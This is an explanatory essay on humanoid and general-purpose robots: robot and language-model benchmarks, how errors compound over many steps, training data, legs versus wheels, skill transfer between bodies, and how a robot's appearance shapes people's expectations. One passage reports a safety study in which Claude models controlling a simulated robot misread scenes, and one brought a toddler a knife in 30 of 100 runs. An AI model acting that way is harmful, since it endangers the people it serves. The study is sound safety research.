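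Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance considerably and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line (Song, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is a good sign, because moving from a laboratory to a factory often exposes weaknesses. But a few weeks of training for one job is still specialisation. The trial is evidence that a general model can be a good starting point, not that it can do any factory job without further training.

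DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% covers, how long each took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, whereas 480 successes in 500 would narrow that range to about 94% to 97%. If the 96% refers to single brackets rather than whole containers, a container that needs ten brackets would come out right only about two-thirds of the time without a correction.

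DeepMind also tested the model in its laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. 凤凰网 reports that success rates were 30 to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and that speeds were 20 to 30% higher. A 100% improvement doubles the baseline success rate, so the final rate depends on how high the baseline was.

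Some of the earlier scores were low. According to humanoid.guide, Gemini Robotics 2 with multi-fingered hands had removed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. Doubling the bulb installation score to 72% would be a large gain, but more than a quarter of attempts would still fail. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder than unscrewing it because the threads have to line up first.

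### Language models at the controls

General-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude were not built for robots, but during 2026 they became surprisingly good at controlling them. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well these models could control a simulated Unitree G1, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details.

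OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought, and walking the robot to its goal. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. The other models also completed the walking task every time.

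The models did worst at everyday chores. In 90 attempts, they together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. The tasks with perfect scores depended on working out an answer or pressing and moving stiff objects, whereas laundry is soft and a dish has to fit into a crowded rack. The results resemble those for hands, where robots have the most trouble when contact is complicated.

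A simulator simplifies cloth, friction and liquids, and it can leave out overheating motors and worn cables. It can also pause while a model works out its next command, but in the real world a dropped cup keeps falling. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, describes language models that control robots as currently slow to respond and possibly less reliable than established robotic systems. Its author expects both problems to be solvable.

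Camera images are cleaner in simulation too. On a working robot, glare, dirt and the robot's own moving arms interfere with the camera's view. When RoboColiseum's testers added noise or blocked part of the view, all four language models tested did worse (新智元).

How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. At the time of those tests, no leading language model could control a humanoid without such a controller. The system at Mercedes-Benz divided the work similarly, with one model tracking the job and another moving the arms.

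Test results conflict on whether language models now beat dedicated robot policies. On RoboColiseum in October 2026, language models were well ahead at following instructions and spatial understanding, but a dedicated policy called Paimon beat all four language models at general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies in which Astra beat the best vision-language-action models at manipulation. The tests used different tasks and control software, and newer models came out within weeks of each other.

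Progress has been very fast on a wider set of tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every policy designed for robots. But the best policy still fell short of 80% on most tasks, and Playground notes that robots remain slow and the best systems cost the most to run.

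Sound judgement in text does not automatically carry over to action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first in writing and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model that knows toddlers should not have knives must also recognise the knife and the toddler to act on that knowledge. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results do not show how often such failures would happen in a home.

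### Small errors over many steps

A success rate that looks high for one step can be poor for a whole job. Suppose that loading a dishwasher takes 20 steps, that the robot gets each one right with probability p, and that any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself 20 times:

chance of finishing = p²⁰

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 82% of its 20-step jobs. At 95% per step, it would finish about 36%. To finish 99% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

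People also often make mistakes at small steps, but they notice and try again. If a robot can notice and undo a fraction r of its mistakes and then retry the step once, its chance of completing the step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r × p. The table shows the effect on a 20-step job.

| Success at each step | No recovery | Recovers from half of mistakes | Recovers from every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
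| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and can always try again will finish more jobs than one that gets each step right 99% of the time but can never retry. Improving recovery may therefore be an easier way to make robots reliable than making every movement nearly perfect. But if one mistake in ten is permanent, such as a broken glass, the first robot will finish only about 90% of 20-step jobs, even with unlimited retries after its other mistakes.

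The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. It is often less likely, because whatever caused the mistake is still there. Retries add very little unless the robot has some memory of what it has tried. In one RoboColiseum experiment, a language model had to put a block into a box in four layouts. It succeeded in all four with its full control system, but in only two after the testers removed its record of earlier actions. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement to place it (新智元).

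The robot also needs to detect when something has gone wrong. When testers removed the model's feedback on how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Recovering from errors can keep the success rate high but make the robot too slow to be useful, so a test should record time as well as success.

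Real mistakes are not fully independent either. If a robot does well in most kitchens but always fails in a few dark ones, its 5% of failed steps may all happen there. It would then finish more jobs overall than the formula predicts, but none in the dark kitchens. This is another reason to test robots in many places and report the results for each.

Newman lists some surprises that a robot can't handle just by trying again, such as a stuck bolt, a rotten vegetable or a child running into the kitchen. In these cases, the robot has to change its plan. Language models may help, since they are best at planning, but a new plan is useful only if the robot can carry out the new steps.

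### Whether more data will be enough

Companies that train robots on demonstrations expect their methods to improve with more demonstrations and video of people at work. Language models improved greatly as companies trained them on more text, and the results for π0.5 and π0.7 suggest that robots also benefit from training data that covers more homes and more varied tasks. According to Newsroom America, Hurst calls the premise that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed. This fits Hurst's view that software cannot make up for the wrong mechanics.

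Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the neural networks now used for images, doubts the method itself. At the Davos conference in January 2026, he said that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that approaches that succeeded for language do not work for robotics. Text has a fixed vocabulary, so a network can give a probability to every possible next word. The physical world has no comparable list of possible next events, and much of what a camera records, such as the movement of leaves, is impossible to predict in detail and irrelevant to the task. LeCun therefore favours models that learn to predict the important consequences of an action and use those predictions to plan, and he has a company that develops them.

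Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot data at 100,000 years in a 2025 Science Robotics article, *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics*. The figure is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A large model might train on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without breaks. Recordings of robots total far less time. Language models could be trained on internet text that people had already written for other reasons, but companies have to pay for most robot demonstrations.

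The journal published the estimate alongside a debate among roboticists over whether data will solve robotics. Reading time is arguably a poor unit for comparing robot data with text. An hour of robot data contains several streams of images and up to 180,000 commands, far more data than an hour of reading, although consecutive frames are usually almost identical. A robot also may not need as much experience to wash dishes as a language model needs to write about every subject.

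A stronger reply is that robots can build on earlier training. π0.7 started from a network already trained on images and text, and the language models in the Artificial Analysis test needed only five practice attempts at each task. The language models' success counts against the broadest version of LeCun's claim, because skills learned largely from text carried over to a simulated robot. But they carried over best to planning and simple contact. The failures with dishes and laundry are consistent with the view that language data lacks much of the information needed to handle objects, including how they feel to the touch.

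Video of people could supply some of the training data, although Brooks and Goldberg doubt that it can teach dexterity by itself. Ai and colleagues used it more narrowly, as one of many ingredients. It helps train the network that generates images of the next stage, while robot recordings are used to train the arms to reach it. Their results better support combining video with robot demonstrations than replacing the demonstrations.

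Goldberg proposes that engineers use conventional methods, such as measuring, planning and hand-written control, to make robots good enough for useful work now, so that the robots can collect data on the job. Counterpoint reports that about 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. If that many robots worked eight hours a day and shared everything they recorded, they would collect 100,000 years of data in about eight years.

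Most of those robots do no such work, however, and competing companies have little reason to share their recordings. The data would also be repetitive, because robots make money by doing the same thing many times. After a robot has moved a million plastic bins, recording one more adds very little that would help it peel an orange. In the π0.7 experiment, removing the most varied recordings hurt performance far more than removing the same amount at random.

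## Whether general-purpose work needs a human shape

Varied training data helps a robot of any shape do unfamiliar jobs. A general-purpose robot could have a non-humanoid body, such as two arms on a wheeled base. Such a robot is the humanoid's closest rival, because it could run similar policies and do many of the same jobs. Brooks quotes Figure's Brett Adcock, who leaves out this option when he presents a choice between "millions of different types of robots serving unique tasks" and "one humanoid robot with a general interface".

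Supporters of the human shape argue that a humanoid fits buildings and tools made for people, that it can learn more easily from human movement, that making one design in huge numbers is cheaper than making many designs, and that buyers understand at once what a humanoid is for.

### Buildings and tools made for people

"We've designed our world for the human form," Figure said when it introduced its first robot, as quoted in *Robotics Startup Figure Unveils a "Feature-Complete Electromechanical Humanoid" Assistant, Figure 01*. *Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots*, a post on the blog Pointers Gone Wild, gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that a robot with legs can climb stairs, walk up a steep street, crawl under a desk to plug in a cable and take a robotaxi to its own repair appointment, while a wheeled robot would often need a person's help, which defeats the purpose of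 having a helper. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, makes a similar case for factories, saying that traditional industrial robots need 12 to 18 months of changes to a site, while a humanoid can quickly take a place beside human workers.

The blog post adds that nobody yet knows how to build the AI for a general-purpose robot, so it makes sense to start with a body known to work in human surroundings. People show that such a body exists, but this doesn't show that a machine sharing only their outline would work there too.

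The argument also covers several features that a designer can choose separately.

| Feature | What it is good for | Whether it has to look human |
|---|---|---|
| Height and reach | Floors, worktops and high shelves | No; a column that rises and folds can do the same |
| Narrow body | Doorways and aisles | No, but a narrow wheeled base tips over more easily |
| Two arms | Holding a jar while opening it, carrying a wide box | No; the arms can be any shape that reaches |
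| Fingers | Scissors, triggers and other tools shaped for a hand | Partly; simple grippers manage many tools |
| Cameras at head height | Seeing over a worktop | No; the cameras don't need a face around them |
| Legs | Stairs, kerbs and ladders | No; four legs can also climb stairs |
| Knees that bend forward | Sitting in a car or on a chair | Yes, for an ordinary seat |
| Face and human gait | Appearance and communication | They add nothing to lifting or grasping |

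Some companies already choose among these features. Genesis AI's Eno robot has a wheeled base and a tower-like body that changes height and folds down, according to CyberGuy's *New wheeled robot says no thanks to humanoid hype*. The company says industrial customers asked for wheels, but it modelled the robot's hands on human hands. Such a body also weakens the example of the cable under the desk, because the robot has to reach low but doesn't necessarily have to kneel.

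Many buildings also suit wheels better than the argument implies. Accessibility laws in many countries require new public buildings to have ramps, lifts and wide doorways for wheelchair users. Private houses are much less likely to have these features, so the case for legs is stronger in homes than in offices or hospitals.

### When legs are worth having

Stairs are the clearest case for legs. If something pushes a simple wheel against a step, the wheel can roll over it only if the step is lower than the axle. The horizontal push it needs, as a multiple of the load on the wheel, is:

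√(2rh − h²) / (r − h)

Here r is the wheel's radius and h is the height of the step. A wheel with a radius of 10 cm needs a push of 0.75 times its load to get over a 2 cm door threshold. A typical stair is about 18 cm high, so even a wheel with a radius of 25 cm would need a push of 3.4 times its load. Driven wheels with good grip do better, but a robot that climbs stairs generally needs legs, tracks or wheels on movable legs. The Chinese company Run Robotics has built a robot for rough ground with a human-like upper body on a four-wheeled chassis (Electronics360, 2026).

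Wheels are more stable than legs on level floors. In the pendulum model of balance, a robot with locked wheels stays upright after a push if the push leaves it moving slower than w × b, where b is half the width of its base and w depends on the height of its centre of mass. With a base 60 cm wide and a centre of mass 70 cm up, the limit is about 1.1 m/s. A humanoid balanced on one narrow foot has to take a step at about 0.17 m/s, though stepping lets it recover. The wheeled robot's advantage also shrinks as it gets taller and narrower. With a 40 cm base and its centre of mass raised to 1 m as it reaches up, its limit falls to about 0.6 m/s. A tall wheeled robot therefore needs a heavy base, or a wide one that may not fit the aisle.

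Wheels also save energy. On a hard floor, rolling resistance is roughly 2% of a robot's weight, so a 90 kg robot uses about 18 joules per metre to roll. A person of that weight burns around 300 joules of food energy per metre of walking, which muscles turn into about 60 to 75 joules of work. A humanoid without tendons to recycle energy is unlikely to need less work than that. The difference matters most when the robot stands at a worktop, because a wheeled robot can put on its brakes while a humanoid's leg motors keep drawing current.

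Holson prefers a "centaur", his term for a wheeled base with arms and a head. He told Scientific American that this design is much easier to make safe because it avoids the dangers of balancing on two legs. To him, humanoid companies seem to hope their robots will be valuable enough that society tolerates the danger, as it does with cars. Robust.AI makes wheeled robots, so Holson has a commercial interest in favoring wheels. His colleague Brooks notes that even wheeled robots have great difficulty getting safety approval.

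Wheels can also let a robot lift more. RoboForce's chief executive, Leo Ma, says its four-wheeled Titan can lift more than humanoids, according to The Decoder's *'There is a great invention called wheels,' says the RoboForce CEO*. This is probably true for a heavy machine on a flat floor, though a humanoid could still carry a lighter load upstairs.

Pointers Gone Wild replies that wheels might make a robot only 20% cheaper, and that this saving isn't worth the lost abilities. The 20% is an assumption. If it's right and both robots work equally fast, the wheeled one costs less per job unless at least a fifth of the jobs require legs. Jobs in a single-level warehouse would rarely reach that share, but those in a house with bedrooms upstairs might. Adding a second wheeled robot for the upper floor would bring the total cost to 60% more than that of one legged robot.

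### Moving a skill to another body

If each new body needed completely new training, it would make sense to choose one body and keep it. Researchers have therefore tested how well skills transfer between robots, and *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. Knowledge of what a task involves transfers most easily, while grips and contact depend heavily on the particular body. A robot given a hand with fewer fingers can keep the goal "lift the cup" but has to hold the cup differently.

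*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports one of the best results for transferring a model from one robot to another. The model was trained on a UR3 arm, which has six joints, and then used on a Flexiv arm, which has seven. Its average success across six tasks fell only from 63.9% to 62.2%. The model specifies where the end of the arm should go, not the angle of every joint, so the joint movements can be worked out separately for each arm.

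The format of a robot's commands can determine whether a skill transfers at all. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) tested whether a simulated pick-and-place skill would transfer from a UR5 arm to a Fanuc arm when the base position and gripper coordinates also changed. The paper's method kept a high success rate without retraining, but the other command formats failed completely. When a few demonstrations on the new arm were added, policies that commanded joint angles adapted worst.

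*Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) reports a stricter test in simulation. Researchers trained one policy on demonstrations from two two-armed robots, each performing a separate set of tasks, then tested each robot on the tasks that only the other had demonstrated. The success rate more than doubled when the policy predicted a code for each movement that both robots shared, instead of each robot's own commands.

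Skills can therefore transfer between industrial arms even though neither arm has a human shape. Engineers still have work to do on each new robot. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by where most of that remaining work lies, and put none under safe stopping and recovery. They warn that this means only that the problem has not yet become a central topic, not that researchers have solved it.

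The survey also supports part of the case for standard bodies, because a large policy is easier to train for a body that many robots share. But this benefit comes from the robots being alike, so 10,000 identical wheeled robots would provide it too.

### Whether human video favours human-like robots

The human shape could be an advantage when the training data comes from people. Figure justifies its plan to train on human video by saying that humanoids' "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", as Brooks quotes. The supply of video is enormous, with about 82 years' worth uploaded to YouTube every day by Pointers Gone Wild's estimate. Pointers Gone Wild also argues that copying a person using a leaf blower would be much harder for a robot with spider-like limbs than for a humanoid.

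Two-armed robots with simple grippers also benefit from human video. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks and added the recordings to the robot data used to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. The test for each task involved a new home, new objects or a new rule that appeared only in the human recordings.

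| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Human video did not help the model when it had little or no earlier training on robots, and it helped most after training that included many different robot bodies. In this experiment, human video was useful in much the same way as data from another kind of robot. For clearing the table, it was about as useful as 400 demonstrations by a different robot arm. The model scored 65% with data from the robot that would do the job, compared with 25% with human video.

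In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a robot learns better from people when its hand is human-like. They fitted one robot arm in turn with two different two-finger grippers, a four-fingered hand and a five-fingered hand. For each task, they trained the policy on five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones, and tested it ten times.

Human-like hands had no consistent advantage. When the task was to pick up and place a cube, adding human video to the robot demonstrations raised the four-fingered hand from zero to ten successes in ten attempts, the five-fingered hand from eight to ten, and one gripper from four to ten. Without human video, the other gripper already succeeded every time at this task and in nine of ten attempts at hammering. The five-fingered hand failed every hammering attempt, even with human video, because its short thumb led to a bad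 grip.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each device's movements were from a person's. Both grippers moved more like a person than the jointed hands did, with average distances of about 0.065, compared with 0.075 to 0.078 for the hands. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand's mounting and the arm's joints matter as well as the hand's design. The jointed hands were also hard to hammer with by remote control, and at most three in ten attempts at a demonstration succeeded. With four devices and ten trials per test, these results can't rule out an advantage for better human-like hands, but they do show that looking more like a hand isn't enough to give a device that advantage.

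The best evidence for human-like hands comes from Nvidia's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, converting people's finger movements into commands for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. They then added about 50 hours of closely matched human recordings and four hours of robot data. On difficult tasks such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe, average success was 54% higher than without the human video. As they increased the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average task score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1.

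Finger movements were essential to this result. When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movements alone, the robot did badly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) similarly reports that human video alone helped only a little and that finger movement was one of the main bottlenecks. A two-finger gripper cannot reproduce most of the detail in human finger movements.

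Yet the video also helped a Unitree G1 with quite different, three-fingered hands, raising its success on two tasks by more than 30 percentage points. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) says EgoScale leaves open how much of the gain depends on the human-like hand and whether the method works as well for hands very unlike a person's. Human video needs some conversion even for a humanoid. *IronMind* (2026), a model that learns from human video to control humanoids, has to work around differences between human and robot hands and the lack of torso measurements in the recordings.

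The main EgoScale result came from a robot with a wheeled base, and the researchers kept its base and torso still. In the G1 tests, a separate policy controlled the legs. These experiments support giving a robot good fingers, arms that can follow a person's wrists, and cameras near a person's viewpoint, but they provide no evidence that it needs to walk.

Information about how people handle objects can also be a poor guide for a robot with a different hand, although training can correct much of this. In *ART* (2026), a two-finger gripper controlled directly with such information succeeded in 58.3% of 480 attempts. After a network learned to adapt the information to the gripper, success rose to 86.5%. Some grips remain impossible because of size. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes objects that a person could wrap a hand around but that were too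 wide for one gripper. A gripper that opened wider could hold them and would not need a more human shape.

### One design for many jobs

Much of the case for Adcock's choice rests on mass production. If the cost of a robot falls by 15% each time the total number built doubles, a design built a million times would cost about a fifth as much as one that started at the same cost but was built a thousand times, because it has gone through about ten more doublings. A general-purpose robot could also switch from laundry to dishes, while a specialised machine sits idle between jobs.

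Special-purpose robots would differ in cost because each needs only the parts for its own job. A towel-folding robot needs no legs, and a robot vacuum needs no arms. Different robots can also share motors, cameras, batteries and computers, so a company can make these parts in large numbers without giving every robot the same body. One humanoid can do only one job at a time, whereas a dishwasher, a washing machine and a robot vacuum can all run at once.

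A single design has the least advantage where the work hardly changes. Fortune's *Specialized robots not humanoid robots will dominate robotics*, an opinion article, argues that purpose-built systems will always win in warehouses and other supply-chain work with predictable, repetitive tasks. "Always" is too strong, since a small warehouse may have too little of any one task to justify a specialized machine. But Gulf Today's *Tech gurus say human like robots are next big thing* (2025) notes that the robots on Tesla's factory floors look like purpose-built machines, even though the company is developing a humanoid.

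Mass production favours a general-purpose robot where there are many different small jobs, each too rare to pay for its own machine. But this doesn't determine the robot's shape, because a two-armed robot on wheels could also be mass-produced. Its base would probably be simpler to build than a humanoid's legs.

### A shape people understand

A home robot also has to sell. In *General Purpose home robots have to be humanoids*, vyeevani argues that a product's purpose should be clear without a long explanation. Washing machines and robot vacuums each do one thing, so a new product has to look as if it can do many. Everyone knows that a person can open a door and step over a cable, so buyers don't need to be told what a robot shaped like a person is for. This is a good argument about advertising, but the robot still has to be able to do what buyers expect from its shape.

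Pointers Gone Wild adds that a familiar shape would seem friendlier than a machine with six legs. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, a University of Washington study by Radka, Layne and Cakmak presented in August 2025, tested whether people want humanoids at home. The researchers surveyed 76 adults in the United States and Britain online, in two separate groups. Participants looked at pairs of AI-generated pictures of an older person getting help with one of eight tasks from either a humanoid or a special-purpose robot. The researchers told them to assume every robot had been thoroughly tested and had regulatory approval.

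The first group had 40 participants, who chose as follows.

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

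People's preferences between humanoid and special-purpose robots depend more on the task than Radka and colleagues suggest when they conclude that people prefer special-purpose robots in most cases. Each type came first in four of the eight tasks, and the overall difference was three people. In the second group, of 36, 58.3% chose special-purpose robots first overall and 36.5% chose humanoids. Either overall gap could easily be due to chance, but the large differences for stairs, getting around and vacuuming are much more convincing.

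Special-purpose robots did best where good machines already exist, such as stairlifts, motorised wheelchairs and robot vacuums. Humanoids did better at dressing, cooking and laundry, where the special-purpose robots in the pictures were imaginary too. The picture for cooking may also have affected that result, because it showed the special-purpose robot holding a sharp utensil. People may therefore prefer a familiar machine that works, and be more open to a humanoid where they don't have one.

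Participants who disliked the humanoid called it bulky and a waste for simple jobs, and some said its blank black face reminded them of a security camera. Stairs are the best practical argument for legs, but these participants objected most strongly to a humanoid carrying someone on the stairs, fearing it might trip or run out of power. Most participants still found humanoids acceptable overall and were generally positive about pictures of three real ones doing housework.

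People with experience of assistive robots were more critical. Cakmak's team asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no. One said such a robot would have to be "100 percent safe because I cannot escape it", according to PC Gamer's *'It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it'*. Six people can't represent all disabled people, but they could judge the risk better than participants who only imagined needing help.

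Interest is higher among the wider public. *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 US consumers by the consultancy Altman Solon, found that 65% were interested. This does not contradict the Washington study, because a person can be interested in a home robot and still prefer a simpler machine for a particular job. Neither survey had people live with a humanoid, and it is hard to judge from a picture what sharing a kitchen with a moving, adult-sized machine would be like.

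### What "humanoid" may come to mean

Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. First they will get wheels instead of feet. Later versions will have one, two or three arms, and some will have grippers or suction cups instead of five-fingered hands. Some will have cameras in their hands, or near the crotch to see the ground. Brooks predicts that people will still call all of them humanoids, just as "flying car" has come to mean an electric aircraft that never drives on a road.

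Some robots without legs are already called humanoids. Zheng and colleagues use the word for their wheeled robot. Radka and colleagues mention a review that found nine "humanoid" robots for helping people with disabilities, none of which had legs. Brooks uses the word for Baxter and Sawyer, two factory robots that his former company sold in the thousands. Neither had legs, and Sawyer had only one arm.

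If the meaning of "humanoid" shifts, a forecast can come true even if the robots it described never sell in the predicted numbers. Suppose someone predicts ten million humanoids by 2040, and companies have by then sold one million robots with two legs and two arms and nine million wheeled ones, many with a single arm. The forecast would be exactly right if all of them counted as humanoids, but ten times too high if only those with two legs and two arms did. Investors who had paid for legs and human-like hands could lose their money even as the official number of humanoids met every target.

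A loose definition of "humanoid" also makes sceptics' forecasts hard to test. Brooks's prediction of many "humanoids" would be hard to prove wrong if any robot with an arm could count. A testable forecast has to state how many legs and arms the robots will have, which jobs they will do, and how much of the work they will do without human control.

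## What people infer from a machine that looks human

A familiar shape may help sell a home robot, but it also leads buyers to expect certain abilities. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* begins with the law that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is", and that people will not accept the robot unless it keeps that promise or does slightly better. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* dates the law to July 2024. In The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025), Brooks applies the idea to humanoids, saying that people who see the form think it will "be able to do everything a human can".

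The examples in Brooks's essay come from iRobot, a company he co-founded. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner is a flat disc with a handle. It looks as if a person could pick it up, but it doesn't look able to climb stairs or wash windows, and it can't. The PackBot, a remote-controlled military robot, has tracks like a small tank's, which suggest it can cross rough ground. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, PackBots drove up rubble-covered stairs in the wrecked reactor buildings and pointed their cameras at pressure gauges.

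The visible parts of a machine like the PackBot account for most of the ability they suggest. Its tracks grip rubble whatever software it runs, and its human operators supplied the judgement. A humanoid's arms and fingers are a weaker guide to what it can do, because folding a shirt also takes a control policy that an observer can't see.

Brooks's law is a rule of thumb from years of selling robots, not an experimental result. It combines a claim about what people expect with a forecast that disappointed customers won't come back. Rapid growth in humanoid sales doesn't refute the forecast, because a first order reflects only what the buyer expects, and repeat orders would be a better test.

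### From one task to many others

People also judge a machine by what they see it do. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) distinguished performance, doing a particular task, from competence, the wider ability that a person who could do the task would have. For example, a program of that time could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but unlike a person, it could not help locate the baby or work out where to reach to change its nappy. The first of *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that when people see an AI system perform a task, they immediately estimate its ability in related areas, usually far too high. Brooks also discussed this mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017).

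The same inference works well for people, because all of a person's skills come from one body and one upbringing. Somebody who can chat while carrying a tray can almost certainly wipe a table. But engineers may have trained a robot's walking, talking and gripping separately, so one of these skills is weak evidence of the others. In *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks "How are you?" but can't answer the same question. Another robot might tutor a child well but not notice the child choking on a toy.

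In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how far people generalise from one task. They showed 186 people in the United States videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. The robot dropped the meal in half of the videos. In each video, it either stayed silent, chatted about a basketball game, warned the actor that it was about to move, or chatted and gave the warning. Each participant watched two of the eight versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the robot could do each of 14 jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care.

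Robots that fetched the meal scored 5.3 on average across the 14 jobs, and robots that dropped it scored 4.0. Seeing one success or failure therefore changed what people expected of the robot at very different jobs. Speech had a smaller effect. Robots that spoke scored 4.7 and silent ones 4.3, although speech adds nothing to physical skill. Cha and colleagues used videos partly because their robot could not fetch the meal reliably enough for live trials, so participants who saw a success gave fairly high scores across the 14 jobs to a robot that was unreliable at the task they had watched.

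However, people don't generalise from every improvement. In a smaller experiment, Cha and colleagues cut the time the robot took to fetch the meal from 2.3 minutes to 1.15. Its average rating rose from 3.66 to 4.00, but the difference was not significant, and some participants said speed had no bearing on other tasks. That suggests a robot running a fast half marathon might not lead spectators to expect skilled hands. But only 14 participants remained after the researchers' checks, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

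The inference is also more wrong for some machines than for others. A robot running a broad policy such as π0.7 is more likely to manage a second short chore than a robot trained for only one. Brooks wrote in 2024 that language models "cannot reason at all", but the best of them could add on an abacus in Artificial Analysis's robot test. Even so, the models did badly at everyday chores, so Brooks was right that skill at one task can be a poor guide to skill at another.

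### Ratings of 165 robots

*Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) studied appearance by itself, using pictures of 165 existing robots that people might interact with socially. Each picture showed the front and side of the robot next to a human silhouette or a hand for scale. In the first of three online surveys, 382 people in the United States wrote down what the robots looked like, such as "a person", "a dog" or "a vacuum cleaner". Based on the most common answers, the researchers classed 46 robots as human-like, 28 as animal-like and 91 as machine-like.

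Another 803 people then rated the robots' warmth, competence and tendency to cause discomfort, and 805 rated what the robots could do. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, where zero is neutral.

| What people rated | Human-like | Machine-like | Animal-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Perceiving and interpreting | 0.95 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Handling objects and moving about | −0.22 | −0.58 | −0.84 |
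| Gestures and facial expressions | −0.33 | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| Warmth | −0.58 | −0.83 | −0.65 |
| Discomfort | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.73 |

People expected more of human-like robots than of machine-like ones, rating them 0.69 points higher on perception and 0.36 points higher on handling objects and moving about. Both effects were modest. Whether a robot looked human-like or machine-like explained about 4.6% of the variation in perception ratings and 1.3% in ratings of handling and movement.

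Participants' ratings of competence did not differ significantly between human-like and machine-like robots. They rated even the human-like robots slightly below neutral for handling and movement, so on the whole they doubted that these robots could do much physically, let alone everything a person can.

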